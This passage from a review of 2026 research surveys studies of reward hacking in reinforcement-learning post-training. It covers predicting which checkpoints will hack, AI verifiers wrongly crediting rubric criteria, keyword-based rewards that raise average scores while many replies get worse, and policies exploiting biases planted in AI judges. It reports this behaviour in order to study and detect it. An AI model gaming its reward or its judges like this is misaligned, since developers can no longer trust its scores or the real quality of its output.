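Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict reward hacking from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including the scores, uncertainty, KL divergence and reply length. Given one transition that became hacking and one that didn't, it ranked the hacking one as riskier 82% of the time. But only 6.6% of the test cases were hacking. The regression flagged 30 of those 38 cases, along with 150 that weren't hacking.

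Much of this success may come from recognising the training run. Ranking transitions only by how common hacking was in their setting would give about 75%. The strongest predictor was a high previous score from the main judge, which leaves more room to fall and is more likely to have been lucky. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and runs appeared in both the training and test data. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would work on new prompts or runs.

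*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) applies a stricter test to a related task, predicting which problems a new training run will improve. It holds out whole runs and measures each problem with dozens of samples. For two base models, the gains of one existing checkpoint had median correlations of 0.50 and 0.33 with those of a checkpoint from a different family. Some effects of training are therefore predictable across runs, but nobody has yet shown this for Abahana's hacking labels.

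### Larger studies of individual prompts

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. An AI verifier decided which criteria each reply met. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited on 300 test prompts in each of two fields, and measured how many of these new credits a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

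With a weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so its quality fell rather than just levelling off as real improvements ran out and chance errors continued. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting.

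They also propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those replies are when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of training. The gap might also help diagnose stagnation. A policy that has stopped changing but writes better replies when given the rubric probably has more to learn.

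Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, confirm at a larger scale that a model's average quality can rise while many of its replies get worse. They trained models that answer questions about images, using rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. When the reward checked replies for keywords from a reference answer, a 32-billion-parameter model's average quality rose by 0.22 points on a 10-point scale, but 26.4% of its replies were worse than before training. An 8-billion-parameter model's average rose by only 0.01 points, and 41.7% of its replies were worse. A large AI model judged quality, so some of these declines may be noise.

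The researchers separate new failures from inherited ones by measuring what share of the replies whose reward rose show hacking. If that share is higher than the share among all replies, the gains in reward are concentrated in replies that show hacking. This comparison covers only the new reply, so a developer should also check whether the old one had the same fault.

Hacking can also take a long time to appear. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight known biases in AI judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A few hundred steps without hacking are therefore weak evidence that the reward has no exploitable flaw.
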